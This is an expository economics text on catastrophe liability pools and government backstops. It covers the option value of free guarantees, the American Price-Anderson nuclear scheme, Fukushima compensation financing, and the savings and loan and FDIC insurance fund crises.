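A government that covers losses above a pool's limit without charge gives away something investors normally pay for. Merton (1977) showed in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* that guaranteeing a bank's deposits is equivalent to giving the bank a put option, the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains that the standard option-pricing formula then gives the cost of the guarantee from inputs such as the value and volatility of the underlying assets.

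When a bank's deposits are guaranteed, its owners can gain from holding more volatile assets even if the average return stays the same. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million and owns assets worth $105 million. If those assets are equally likely to end the year at $100 million or $110 million, the guarantor never pays, and the owners keep $5 million on average. If the bank switches to assets that are equally likely to end the year at $85 million or $125 million, their average value is unchanged, but the owners keep either nothing or $25 million, an average of $12.5 million. The guarantor pays either $15 million or nothing, an average of $7.5 million, which equals the owners' average gain from the switch.

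A backstop for accidents has a similar form. The state pays nothing while claims stay below $15 billion and every dollar above that. With a 1% yearly chance of an $85 billion shortfall, the guarantee is worth $850 million a year, ten times the earlier figure for a one-in-a-thousand accident. This is the average cost, and taxpayers, like a private reinsurer, might reasonably want extra for bearing such a large risk. If the company adopted the safety programme, the guarantee's value would fall to $425 million, so not adopting it costs the state $425 million a year.

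A fund can charge its members the right price for the losses it covers itself and still leave most of the risk unpriced. Episcopos's *The Implied Bank Insurance Fund Under Credit Risk* divides the value of deposit insurance into an explicit part, which depends on the fund's own assets, and an implicit part, which depends on outside money. In the accident example, the pool's own part is 1% of $15 billion, or $150 million a year. If a legislature collected that amount, members would pay the expected cost of every claim the pool could meet but nothing for the other 85% of expected claims.

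For banks, market prices can reveal some of a guarantee's hidden value. *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) found evidence of this in options traded during the 2007–2009 crisis. Nobody trades the risk of most industrial accidents, so the value of a guarantee covering them depends on someone's estimate of how likely they are.

It is also less obvious who benefits than it is with banks. A bank gains directly from a guarantee because its depositors will accept a lower return. The victims of an industrial accident usually have no such bargain with the company. If the company can lose only $15 billion with or without the guarantee, the state's $85 billion goes to people who would otherwise have gone without it, and the programme is worth the same $75 million to the company either way.

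The guarantee can still reduce care indirectly. Neighbours and legislators may accept an activity they would otherwise have stopped, or allowed only with better insurance. The company may obtain a liability cap as part of the deal, and with a $2 billion cap the programme would save it only $10 million a year. The government may also rescue the company along with the victims, through cheap loans or public contracts, in which case even the first $15 billion is no longer fully at risk.

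### Why a government cannot promise to refuse

If the prospect of help makes companies careless, a government might announce that it will never help, but companies may not believe it. The economist James Buchanan described this problem in 1975 as the Samaritan's dilemma. A Samaritan who wants a recipient to make an effort could perhaps get it by threatening to withhold charity. But the Samaritan prefers to give when the recipient is actually in need, and the recipient knows this in advance, so the threat does not work.

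In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a more general problem called time inconsistency. The best policy to announce may no longer be the best policy when the time comes to carry it out. One of their examples was a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. It can say it will never pay for flood defences, but people expect it to protect houses once they exist, so they build, and the government then protects them.

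The same thing happens with an accident. By the time a minister decides whether to pay the $85 billion, the company has already chosen its level of care, so refusing cannot prevent the accident. Refusing might make other companies more careful, but if the next accident is decades away, a later government will get the benefit, while the current one faces victims who can vote. Trout concludes that governments cannot credibly commit to withholding relief after a major disaster, or to letting a critical part of the economy fail.

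A government should find it easier to let a company fail than to abandon its victims. It can pay the victims in full while the owners lose everything, which preserves whatever incentive to take care the company's assets provide. Trout briefly examined the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that government charity was quite limited, although the companies responsible relied on public emergency services and funds. Those companies, however, could afford to pay. Letting a company fail is much harder if the government regards its industry as essential to national security.

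### Whether to write the guarantee down

If the government is going to cover the losses anyway, it may as well charge for the guarantee. With an explicit guarantee priced according to risk, the company in the example pays a fee of $850 million a year without the safety programme and $425 million with it. The programme saves the company $425 million in fees and $75 million in expected liability, which together equal the full $500 million that society gains, so the company buys it. Even a fee of only 30% of the expected cost would be enough to make the programme worth buying, provided the fee still fell by half when the company halved the risk.

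A written guarantee can also come with conditions, such as inspections or a minimum amount of private cover. Guarantors with their own money at stake do seem to use such powers: *The value of guarantor monitoring*, a study of Chinese bonds, found that companies with guarantors invested and borrowed more conservatively. Trout adds that the American backstops for terrorism and nuclear accidents both led companies to carry more private insurance, because private firms were willing to commit more of their own money once they knew that the government would take the rest. (In the nuclear case the law also required it.)

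The main objection is that writing a guarantee into law increases its expected cost to taxpayers. If people previously thought there was an even chance that the government would pay, the implicit guarantee costs taxpayers an average of $425 million a year, and putting it into law doubles that. This may be worthwhile if the fee makes the company safer, but if lobbying reduces the fee to zero, the law only doubles the subsidy.

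Governments have a poor record of pricing guarantees, and Trout, who favours charging for them, concedes that governments find it difficult. The American terrorism programme charges nothing in advance and collects an essentially flat rate after a loss, and there is some evidence that it has made insurers less careful. Adequate fees are also hard to defend politically, because the few companies that pay them every year have good reason to fight them, while taxpayers may not see the cost of undercharging for decades. Some proposals would therefore take the pricing away from politicians, for instance by basing it on surveys of experts.

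The case for an explicit guarantee is therefore strongest where nobody believes the government would refuse to pay, because the state already bears nearly all of the risk and even a crude fee is an improvement. Where a refusal is believable, a flat-rate guarantee mostly transfers risk from victims to taxpayers. That may be fair to the victims, but it does not make anyone more careful. Even if a flat fee of $850 million recovered the whole expected cost, the company's incentive to buy the programme would still be $75 million.

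### When insurers make companies safer

Trout asks when insurers do enough to overcome the moral hazard that their own cover creates. (He says that his employer, the AI insurer, did not fund the research.)

An insurer cannot improve on the care a company takes if the company would take the right amount without insurance. Companies may take too little for reasons other than being judgment-proof. Managers who expect to stay for a few years may neglect a once-a-century accident, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. A company that pays for safety research also bears the whole cost while its competitors share the results. An insurer that covers most of an industry gets much more of the benefit, which helps explain why American car insurers jointly pay for crash-test ratings and research into better headlights.

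Insurers have the most room to improve care where accidents are rare, severe and injure outsiders. Customers stop buying products that keep hurting them, which already gives companies some reason to prevent ordinary defects, but few customers will switch suppliers over a 1% chance of disaster to strangers.

Trout was surprised to find that a lack of assets was not the main problem for the largest AI developers. Alphabet and Microsoft had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could survive a $20 billion liability, whereas many start-ups probably could not. He thinks the race for market share weakens care more. The figures are from mid-2025 and already out of date for the start-ups, and $20 billion is far less than the cost of the accidents a pool is meant to cover. A liability cap would matter even to the richest developer.

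Even where many accidents could be prevented, insurers may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent them. After some cyberattacks, Trout reports, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This saves the insurer money but leaves the policyholder less able to prevent the next attack. No-fault liability removes much of the incentive to fight claims this way. After American laws made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Other things also changed in those decades, so it is uncertain how much of the decline was due to insurers.

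Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety, because AI changes so quickly that an insurer's knowledge may soon be out of date. Trout replies that insurers can test an AI system much more cheaply than a nuclear reactor, and that cyber insurers faced a similar problem and now scan their customers' systems continuously. The comparison with cyber insurance is fair for frequent, moderate losses but weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer gets few chances to learn whether its tests found the right dangers.

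The amount any insurer has at stake is also limited. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. If that cover sat above the company's own $15 billion, the company and its insurers would together have $35 billion at stake, and the safety programme would save them $175 million a year, less than the $200 million it costs. The rest of the incentive has to come from whoever bears the losses above $35 billion. If that is the government, it has to charge for the risk or regulate it.

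## Nuclear accident pools in the United States and Japan

In the mid-1950s American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors, because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only $60 million of claims. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited reactor owners' liability and promised federal money to victims. Congress has since replaced most of that federal money with a levy on reactor owners. Japan set no limit on an operator's liability but required only modest cover. No American accident has yet used up the private insurance, but claims from the 2011 Fukushima accident have reached about a hundred times the cover that Japanese law required.

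### The American layers

*Title 42* of the U.S. Code requires the owner of a large reactor to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. The owners of all large U.S. reactors share any claims above that amount. The table uses amounts from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Claims from one accident | Payer | When the money is collected |
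|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 million | Private insurers of the site | Before the accident, through premiums |
| $500 million to $15.5 billion | Owners of all 95 reactors, up to $158.0 million per reactor | After it, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year |
| $15.5 billion to $16.3 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | After it |
| Above $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | No arrangement |

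One consortium, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the policies in the first layer. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. The $500 million is a lifetime total for each site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, so payments for one accident reduce the cover left for the next.

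The levy and its surcharge make up about 97% of the $16.3 billion. Owners have not paid any of that share yet, although the NRC writes that the second tier "contains about $15 billion". Congress described the arrangement more accurately in the U.S. Code's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage contingent cost allocation*, where it found that the scheme gets its money primarily by charging operators after an accident. Price-Anderson is therefore prefunded only for the first $500 million, and the rest depends on competitors' promise to pay for one another's accidents.

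Annual instalments are capped, so the operators of all 95 reactors together owe at most about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting the full levy would run into a seventh year. To pay victims sooner, the NRC has to ask Congress for an advance, or borrow from the Treasury if Congress has already approved the borrowing, and repay it with interest from later instalments. This resembles the small fund with a credit line favoured in theory, except that Congress must first approve the lending.

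Owners may also struggle to pay. A company with ten reactors would owe up to $247 million a year, possibly while regulators kept some of its plants shut. The NRC can postpone part of the bill for hardship, and it can guarantee an owner's payments in return for a claim on the reactor and its revenues. Testimony to the U.S. Senate in 2002 suggested the firmer remedy of making companies prepay the levy or set aside money for it when they take over a reactor's licence.

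Operators owe the same maximum for each reactor regardless of its safety record, so the levy does not reward careful operation. The pool also shrinks by $158 million whenever a reactor leaves the scheme, although the possible damage from each remaining reactor stays the same.

The law concentrates liability on the reactor's owner, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Lawyers call this channelling. Victims have one defendant and one federal court, and after a severe release of radiation the owner must give up most of its legal defences, including that it was not at fault. This makes claims faster and simpler. The disadvantage is that victims cannot claim against a supplier whose design was defective, even if it has large assets. Channelling also makes the pool more important to victims, because ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents.

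### What happens above the limit

Under the U.S. Code, the NRC must indemnify only licensees whose required cover is below $560 million, and every large reactor has far more than that. Many summaries still treat the top layer as the government's. The Congressional Research Service writes at one point that the NRC protects reactor owners against awards above the limit, but later adds that any further payment needs congressional approval. The Code supports only the later statement.

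If a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of funding, and at least one plan for compensating every valid claim in full. The law commits Congress to review the accident and "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" for full and prompt compensation. A Senate committee gets 20 days to consider a plan, and debate in the full Senate cannot exceed ten hours. These time limits make a vote likely but do not guarantee that Congress will approve a plan, and the law sets aside no money for one.

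The statute also expressly leaves Congress free to tax reactor owners to cover damages above the liability cap. If Congress neither taxed them nor appropriated money, victims would bear all losses above $16.3 billion, even if the company at fault still had assets.

The clause is firmer than the vague expectation behind most implicit guarantees, but it specifies no amount or fee and does not guarantee payment. As with the federal promise for commercial space launches, payment depends on a later appropriation.

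Once a court finds that claims may be more than the limit, total payments cannot exceed 15% of that limit, or about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The court then approves a plan that divides the money among claims for injuries, property damage and illnesses that may appear years later. The rule prevents early claimants from emptying the pool before anyone knows how many cancers the accident caused, but victims with large immediate losses may have to wait.

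### How Congress removed the federal layer

Under the original act, a reactor owner bought $60 million of insurance and the government explicitly guaranteed the next $500 million for a fee. The law still sets that fee at $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, or $90,000 for a reactor of three million kilowatts. That would have covered the expected cost of the guarantee if an accident used up the whole $500 million about once in 5,600 reactor-years. At the insurers' 1970s estimate of one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, the fee was adequate only if fewer than one in fourteen of those incidents used up the whole amount.

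The legislation reduced the federal share by one dollar for every dollar of private cover above $60 million, so the government owed at most $560 million minus the private cover. In 1975 Congress used this formula to phase out the guarantee, as Cannon (1975) explained to President Gerald Ford in a White House memo, *H.R. 8631*. Congress created a levy of between $2 million and $5 million per reactor and counted it as private cover. With the $140 million of insurance on sale in 1979, a $5 million levy on 84 reactors would have reduced the federal share to zero.

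At first this saved the taxpayer money without giving victims any more. Total cover had been $560 million since 1957 and began to grow only once private cover passed that amount. The limit for a power plant was about $715 million before Congress raised it to some $7.3 billion in 1988, according to *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study for a group of nuclear contractors. Most of the increase came from raising the levy to $63 million per reactor.

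The Supreme Court upheld the cap as constitutional in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). A lower court had struck it down, partly because victims might receive too little and partly because it might encourage carelessness. The Supreme Court held that $560 million, together with Congress's commitment to do whatever was necessary after a larger accident, was a fair substitute for suing a company that might run out of money. The commitment therefore helped justify the cap, even though it did not oblige Congress to pay any particular sum.

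The Court also thought the cap would not make operators careless, because the NRC would still review their plants and a utility would probably bear the largest loss from its own accident. The accident at Three Mile Island the next year fitted this reasoning, since cleaning up the reactor cost roughly $1 billion, many times what the public received. Fukushima did not fit it, because compensation there is likely to be more than twice the lowest current estimate for decommissioning the plant, ¥5.8 trillion.

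Explicit federal guarantees still cover smaller reactors and government contractors. The operator of a reactor below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of insurance and pays no levy, and the government covers claims above the insurance up to a total of $560 million. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water, and a single $74 million policy could cover all six. A company that would find the levy expensive therefore has a reason to build reactors just below the threshold.

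The government pays all claims against contractors at Department of Energy sites, up to $16.6 billion. Brown reports that Congress repeatedly refused to make an exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Congress relied instead on penalties for safety violations, which for non-profit contractors cannot exceed their management fees.

In March 2024 Congress extended the government's authority to bring new reactors into the scheme by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Existing reactors would have kept their protection even without the extension.

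### Claims after Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island is the largest test of the American scheme so far. One of the Pennsylvania plant's reactors partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Insurance staff arrived the next day and opened an office two days later, according to *Position Statement #54* from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports the Price-Anderson Act. By 2 April they had advanced money to 2,400 people for hotels and other living expenses, without asking them to give up any legal claims.

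Evacuation payments eventually came to about $1.2 million for 3,170 claimants, and 636 people received a total of about $92,000 for lost wages. In 1981 the insurers settled a combined lawsuit for $25 million, with $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. Other claims continued until 2003. The NRC puts the total at about $71 million. Through 1997, about $42 million had gone to settlements and $28 million to expenses, so about 40% of the money did not reach victims.

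The total was about half the $140 million of insurance available, and owners never had to pay the levy. The response shows that insurers with cash can pay people within days of an accident. It gives little evidence of whether dozens of owners would pay a levy for seven years, or what Congress would do about a shortfall. According to the American Nuclear Society, the nuclear insurance pools paid about $522 million between 1957 and 2018, including claims on policies that companies bought voluntarily. That is about 3% of what the scheme could now raise for one accident.

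### Operators' inspections of one another

After Three Mile Island, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include staff from other companies' plants to inspect reactors and report to senior management. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, takes those inspections into account.

NEIL mainly insures owners against damage to their own plants and the cost of long outages. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property cover at each site so that the owner can stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor. NEIL is currently the only company that sells this cover, and the public cannot claim on it. NEIL does carry a small share of the risk from public claims, because American Nuclear Insurers passes about a third of its liability exposure to NEIL and reinsurers abroad.

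NEIL therefore gains from precautions that prevent a meltdown, which would destroy the reactor it insures. It gains much less from precautions that matter only after a meltdown, such as a stronger containment building or a better evacuation plan, because the reactor is lost either way and most of the benefit goes to people outside the plant. The public depends mainly on the NRC for those precautions.

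The levy also explains only part of why operators monitor one another. Even without a compensation scheme, they would have reason to do so, because an accident elsewhere could close their own reactors. A typical large reactor of 1,000 megawatts, running 90% of the time, produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, which earns about $315 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. A six-month closure would therefore cost its owner about as much revenue as the entire $158 million levy.

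### Who paid for Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), solely liable, with no cap. The cover required for the site is usually given as ¥120 billion. If claims exceeded that, the law allowed the government to help with parliament's approval, but did not fix an amount.

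Japan's Board of Audit reported in November 2026 that TEPCO had paid ¥11.68 trillion in compensation by March 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's news article *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). Evacuees, businesses and other victims received ¥7.94 trillion. The other ¥3.74 trillion reimbursed public authorities for removing contamination and storing the waste.

TEPCO's estimate of total compensation rose from ¥12.32 trillion in August 2021 to ¥13.76 trillion in March 2026, and the auditors expect further increases. One cause was a series of court rulings that led an official panel to widen compensation for mental suffering in 2022. TEPCO estimated that this would add about ¥385 billion for 1.48 million people. By March 2026 it had paid 1.37 million of them, but it could not send claim forms to about 60,000 people, mostly because it did not know where they lived. TEPCO also now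 compensates for losses from foreign restrictions on Japanese seafood after it began releasing treated water into the sea in 2023. A fund that closed ten years after the accident would not have covered the added payments for mental suffering or the seafood losses.

TEPCO could not have paid such sums itself, so in 2011 parliament created a state-backed body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, to provide the money. The government gives the corporation special bonds to exchange for cash when TEPCO needs to pay claims. The 2024 budget raised the limit on these bonds from ¥13.5 trillion to ¥15.4 trillion. By March 2026 the corporation had passed ¥11.50 trillion to TEPCO, and TEPCO was still announcing new assistance in November.

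The money reaches TEPCO as a grant, but the government plans to recover all of it through the corporation from four sources:

- All nuclear operators pay a general levy that totals ¥194.6 billion a year. TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion of this, and companies that had nothing to do with the accident pay the rest.
- TEPCO alone pays a special levy, which depends on its finances. It was zero for fiscal 2022, ¥230 billion for 2023 and ¥40 billion for 2025.
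- The corporation owns TEPCO shares and is supposed to sell them eventually.
- The government itself pays the corporation for the cost of storing contaminated soil, so part of the repayment is public money returning to the Treasury.

By the latest count the corporation had returned ¥3.58 trillion and still owed ¥7.92 trillion. The auditors calculate that the government will recover the full ¥15.4 trillion in fiscal 2050, 39 years after the accident, if TEPCO meets its targets and the shares sell for ¥1,500 each. Recovery will take until fiscal 2065 if the special levy stays at ¥40 billion and the shares sell for their recent average of ¥615. The corporation has not sold any shares so far. Even in the better case, TEPCO's own levies supply only about ¥5.1 trillion, a third of the total.

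These calculations leave out interest, which the government pays from general revenue. The government finances the scheme with one-year loans, which cost almost nothing while Japanese interest rates were near zero. At the average rate of March 2026, 1.287%, interest comes to ¥102 billion a year. Even if TEPCO drew no more money and the present debt fell to zero at a constant pace by fiscal 2050, interest at that rate would total about ¥1.3 trillion. Taxpayers would bear that amount although the scheme would officially have recovered everything.

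Electricity customers pay much of the rest. Utilities can recover the general levy through their prices. Since 2020, the regulated charge for using the grid has also included part of the compensation bill, so even customers of suppliers with no reactors contribute.

The Japanese levy was more resilient than theory might suggest. Every reactor in the country had stopped by May 2012, and an industry-wide halt like that can ruin a post-event levy. But the other operators still had income because they were large regional utilities that also burned gas, coal and oil, and their customers had little choice of supplier.

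The state came to the rescue even though the courts did not hold it responsible. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the government was not liable for the accident, as The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) recalls. In January 2026 it dismissed appeals in nine more group lawsuits, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, which left in place rulings that TEPCO owed damages and the government did not. The same article reports that in 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13 trillion. (No executive could have paid it.)

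The government rescued TEPCO as well as the accident's victims. It took effective control of the company and kept it running, which left shareholders with a much diluted stake instead of nothing. The government now relies on TEPCO's profits to recover its money. The Japan News' *Tepco’s Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026) reports that TEPCO expects each reactor it restarts at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant to add ¥100 billion to its yearly earnings. Because the government also regulates those reactors, it has a conflict of interest that a private creditor would not have.

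The estimated ¥13.76 trillion of compensation is about $92 billion at ¥150 to the dollar. If American law treated three meltdowns at one site as a single accident, the US pool would fall $75 billion short. The Congressional Research Service counts each reactor separately and calculates a limit of $47.8 billion, which would still leave $44 billion for Congress to cover.

An American accident might cost less. The American Nuclear Society does not expect damage on the scale of Fukushima in the United States. In 2021 the NRC collected estimates of economic losses outside the plant from reactor owners' risk studies, and they ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The highest estimate is still more than three times what the pool could raise for one reactor.

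### What the liability cap is worth

Several economists have tried to calculate how much the American liability cap saves reactor owners. In effect, they estimate what an owner would have to pay each year to insure losses above the cap, which is the value of the option that owners receive from a free guarantee.

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) used the premiums that insurers charged for the first layer to infer how likely larger accidents were. They estimated the subsidy from the liability cap at roughly $22 million per reactor a year under the 1988 rules. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million, or $237 million a year for the whole industry. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated the subsidy at $600,000 per reactor a year, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

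The estimates differ so much mainly because premiums for small losses contain little information about very large ones. A simple calculation with current figures shows how little. Suppose the average premium of $1.5 million per site equals the insurers' expected claims, every accident costs at least $100 million, and larger accidents follow a Pareto distribution with tail index a. If accidents happen at a rate of λ a year, expected claims on the first $500 million, in units of $100 million, are

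λ × [1 + (1 − 5^(1−a))/(a−1)].

Expected losses between the $16.3 billion limit and a worst possible accident of W are

λ × (163^(1−a) − W^(1−a))/(a−1).

Dividing the second by the first removes λ, which nobody knows, and multiplying by the premium gives the yearly value of the missing insurance.

| Tail index a | Missing insurance per site a year, if the worst accident costs $100 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
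|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| 1.2 | $350,000 | $640,000 |
| 0.7 | $5.4 million | $18.3 million |

All six figures are consistent with the same premium. Published estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for the tail index of nuclear accidents support the bottom row, but they are based on very few large accidents.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had two disasters on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 10,000 reactor-years. If an American reactor had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the average loss above the limit would be about $8.4 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office's figure would be right if the chance were about one in 140,000. American engineers can reasonably argue that Chernobyl's design was far more dangerous than theirs and that regulators have tightened standards since Fukushima,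 but two accidents are too few to show whether these differences lower the risk by a factor of 14.

None of these figures is large compared with the value of the electricity. For the same 1,000-megawatt reactor, $22 million a year is $2.80 per megawatt-hour, and $600,000 is 8 cents. The cap therefore probably isn't what makes nuclear power competitive in an average year. Investors probably value it mainly because it removes a small chance of ruin.

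The estimates also overstate what judgment-proof owners gain, because the cap cannot save a company more than its assets. The levy can leave victims of an accident at such a company better off, since they can draw on $16.3 billion from the whole industry. This is the best argument for the scheme, but it is weaker when the owner is rich, because a rich owner might have paid more than its share of the levy if the law had let victims sue it.

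Defenders also point to the scheme's speed and certainty, and to how little taxpayers have paid so far for accidents at commercial plants. Suppliers might have stayed out of the industry without protection from liability, and the industry still regards the cap as a condition for building new reactors. Critics reply that an industry confident in its safety should be able to accept liability for its accidents, and that the cap hides part of the cost of nuclear power from investors choosing between energy sources. Both sides can cite the industry's clean record, which is good evidence that moderate accidents are rare and that the first layer can cover them, but doesn't show who should pay for a larger accident than the United States has yet had.

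Congress could require the industry to cover a loss as large as Fukushima's. After the first $500 million, owners would owe about $960 million for each of the 95 reactors. At the present limit of $24.7 million per reactor per year, they would need 39 years to pay, which is as long as Japan expects to take if everything goes to plan.

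## Bank, flood and wildfire funds that ran short

No American reactor owner has ever paid a post-event levy, but bank insurance funds have relied on levies more than once. In the 1980s the insurer of American savings and loan associations ran so short of money that taxpayers paid most of the cost. The insurer of American banks ended 2009 with a balance of minus $20.9 billion, and the banks refilled the fund themselves. Both insurers had held roughly $1 for every $100 they insured before their crises, so the size of the funds does not explain why only the first needed taxpayers' money.

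### The savings and loan insurer

Savings and loan associations took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured the deposits and charged the associations premiums. In 1980 it held $6.5 billion, while the roughly 4,000 associations it covered had $604 billion of assets, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

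Interest rates then rose so high that associations had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. Almost every member held the same kind of asset, so almost all of them lost money at once. The industry lost $8.7 billion in 1981 and 1982. At the end of 1982, there were 415 insolvent associations with $220 billion in assets. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, four times what FSLIC held.

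FSLIC could not have covered the difference by charging the surviving associations, because the whole industry had only $4 billion of tangible capital after netting the insolvent associations' negative capital against the capital of the healthy ones.

Regulators let most of the insolvent associations stay open, a policy known as forbearance. They cut required capital from 5% of insured deposits to 3% and let associations spread some losses over ten years. A new association could start with $2 million of its owners' money and hold $1.3 billion of assets a year later, which left the owners with 15 cents at stake for every $100 of assets.

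Officials had a reasonable case for waiting, because they expected interest rates to fall and make the old mortgages valuable again. Rates did fall, and the industry as a whole made money from 1983 to 1986. But insured deposits gave the owners of insolvent associations a reason to gamble, and lawmakers had just allowed associations to make riskier loans. There were few supervisors who might have stopped them, and their pay was low. In 1984 savings and loan examiners earned $24,775 on average, compared with $32,505 for examiners at the FDIC.

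| End of year | Insolvent associations | Their assets | FSLIC reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | $0.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 1982 | 415 | $220.0 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 1984 | 695 | $360.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 1986 | 672 | $343.1 billion | −$6.3 billion |
| 1988 | 508 | $297.3 billion | −$75.0 billion |

The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation's reserves fell by less than $1 billion between 1980 and 1984, while the assets of its insolvent members grew about 900-fold. The fund's published balance in 1984 therefore reflected almost none of the problem.

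In 1987 Congress created a corporation to borrow money for the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which the industry would have to repay. The new corporation raised $8.2 billion. By the end of 1988 FSLIC was $75 billion short, and all of the industry's tangible capital, $22 billion, would have covered less than a third of the gap. The Philadelphia Fed's *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990) reported an official estimate that the rescue would cost at least $166 billion, about 20% of the deposits FSLIC had insured.

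Congress abolished FSLIC in August 1989 and gave a new agency $50 billion to close failed associations. Within two years, the official estimate of the agency's costs had risen from $50 billion to between $100 billion and $160 billion. Congress had to approve more money three times, and each delay in funding kept insolvent associations open longer.

Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, two FDIC economists, calculated that closing 1,043 associations between 1986 and 1995 cost $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion (81%) and the industry $29.1 billion. The total is about six times the estimated $25 billion cost of acting in 1983. Inflation and a slump in commercial property account for some of the increase, and the $25 billion estimate assumes that the insolvent associations' debts exceeded their assets by 10%. Even so, forbearance is unlikely to have saved money.

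Some published totals reached $500 billion because they included decades of interest on the government's borrowing. Curry and Shibut exclude that interest. Similarly, someone who borrows $100,000 at 10% to buy a house repays about $316,000 over 30 years, but the price of the house is still $100,000.

The number of savings associations roughly halved during the clean-up, partly through ordinary mergers, so fewer were left to pay. A 1996 law made commercial banks help pay the interest on the 1987 bonds, even though a different fund had insured the banks.

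### How banks refilled their own fund

In March 2008 the FDIC's fund held $52.8 billion, or 1.19% of insured deposits. It might have held more if Congress had let the FDIC collect premiums in good years. According to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of its official history of the crisis, a law in force from 1996 to 2006 prevented it from charging healthy banks while the fund was at or above 1.25% of insured deposits. At any given time in those ten prosperous years, at least 90% of banks paid nothing. Congress then let the FDIC charge all banks again, but gave banks credits for their earlier contributions and limited the fund to 1.50%.

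Between 2008 and 2013, 489 banks failed. The balance of the FDIC's deposit insurance fund fell below zero in the third quarter of 2009 and stayed there for seven quarters. The FDIC still had cash, because the balance subtracts liabilities, which by the end of 2009 included $44 billion for banks it expected to fail. But its cash and Treasury securities had fallen from $53 billion to less than $30 billion in the year to June 2009. In September it forecast that, starting in early 2010, it would need more money than it had.

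The FDIC first collected a special levy of $5.5 billion in September 2009, but its deposit insurance fund's balance still went negative. Banks and savings institutions had lost a combined $3.7 billion in the quarter when the FDIC imposed the levy, and a larger levy would have reduced their capital further at a time when politicians wanted them to lend.

In December 2009 the FDIC made banks pay more than three years of ordinary premiums in advance, a total of $45.7 billion. Accounting rules let a bank record the prepayment as an asset and recognise the expense quarter by quarter, so the FDIC had the cash immediately while the cost to each bank's capital was spread over three years. Banks could spare the cash because they held 8% of their assets in cash and similar balances at the end of 2009, compared with about 5% before the crisis. In effect, they gave their insurer an interest-free loan.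 The FDIC later returned nearly $6 billion it had not needed, according to American Banker's *FDIC to Refund Nearly $6B in Overpaid Assessments*.

The FDIC also had a credit line at the Treasury, which Congress raised in 2009 from $30 billion to $100 billion, and temporarily to $500 billion. The FDIC chose not to use it because the banks would have had to pay the interest and it wanted the industry to fund the insurance directly. But it reduced its special levy partly because the larger line gave it more protection against unexpected failures, so a backstop can lower members' contributions even if the fund never draws on it.

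The banks also had some government help, since the Treasury had bought shares in hundreds of them and the FDIC had guaranteed some of their new debt in return for fees. Still, they had well over $1 trillion of capital against a fund deficit of only $20.9 billion, whereas the savings and loan industry had faced a gap more than three times its capital.

In 2010, Congress raised the minimum size of the FDIC's fund to 1.35% of insured deposits and abolished the upper limit. The FDIC simulated its fund from 1950 to 2010 and found that, with moderate, steady premiums, the fund would have needed more than 2% of insured deposits before each of the period's two banking crises to avoid a negative balance.

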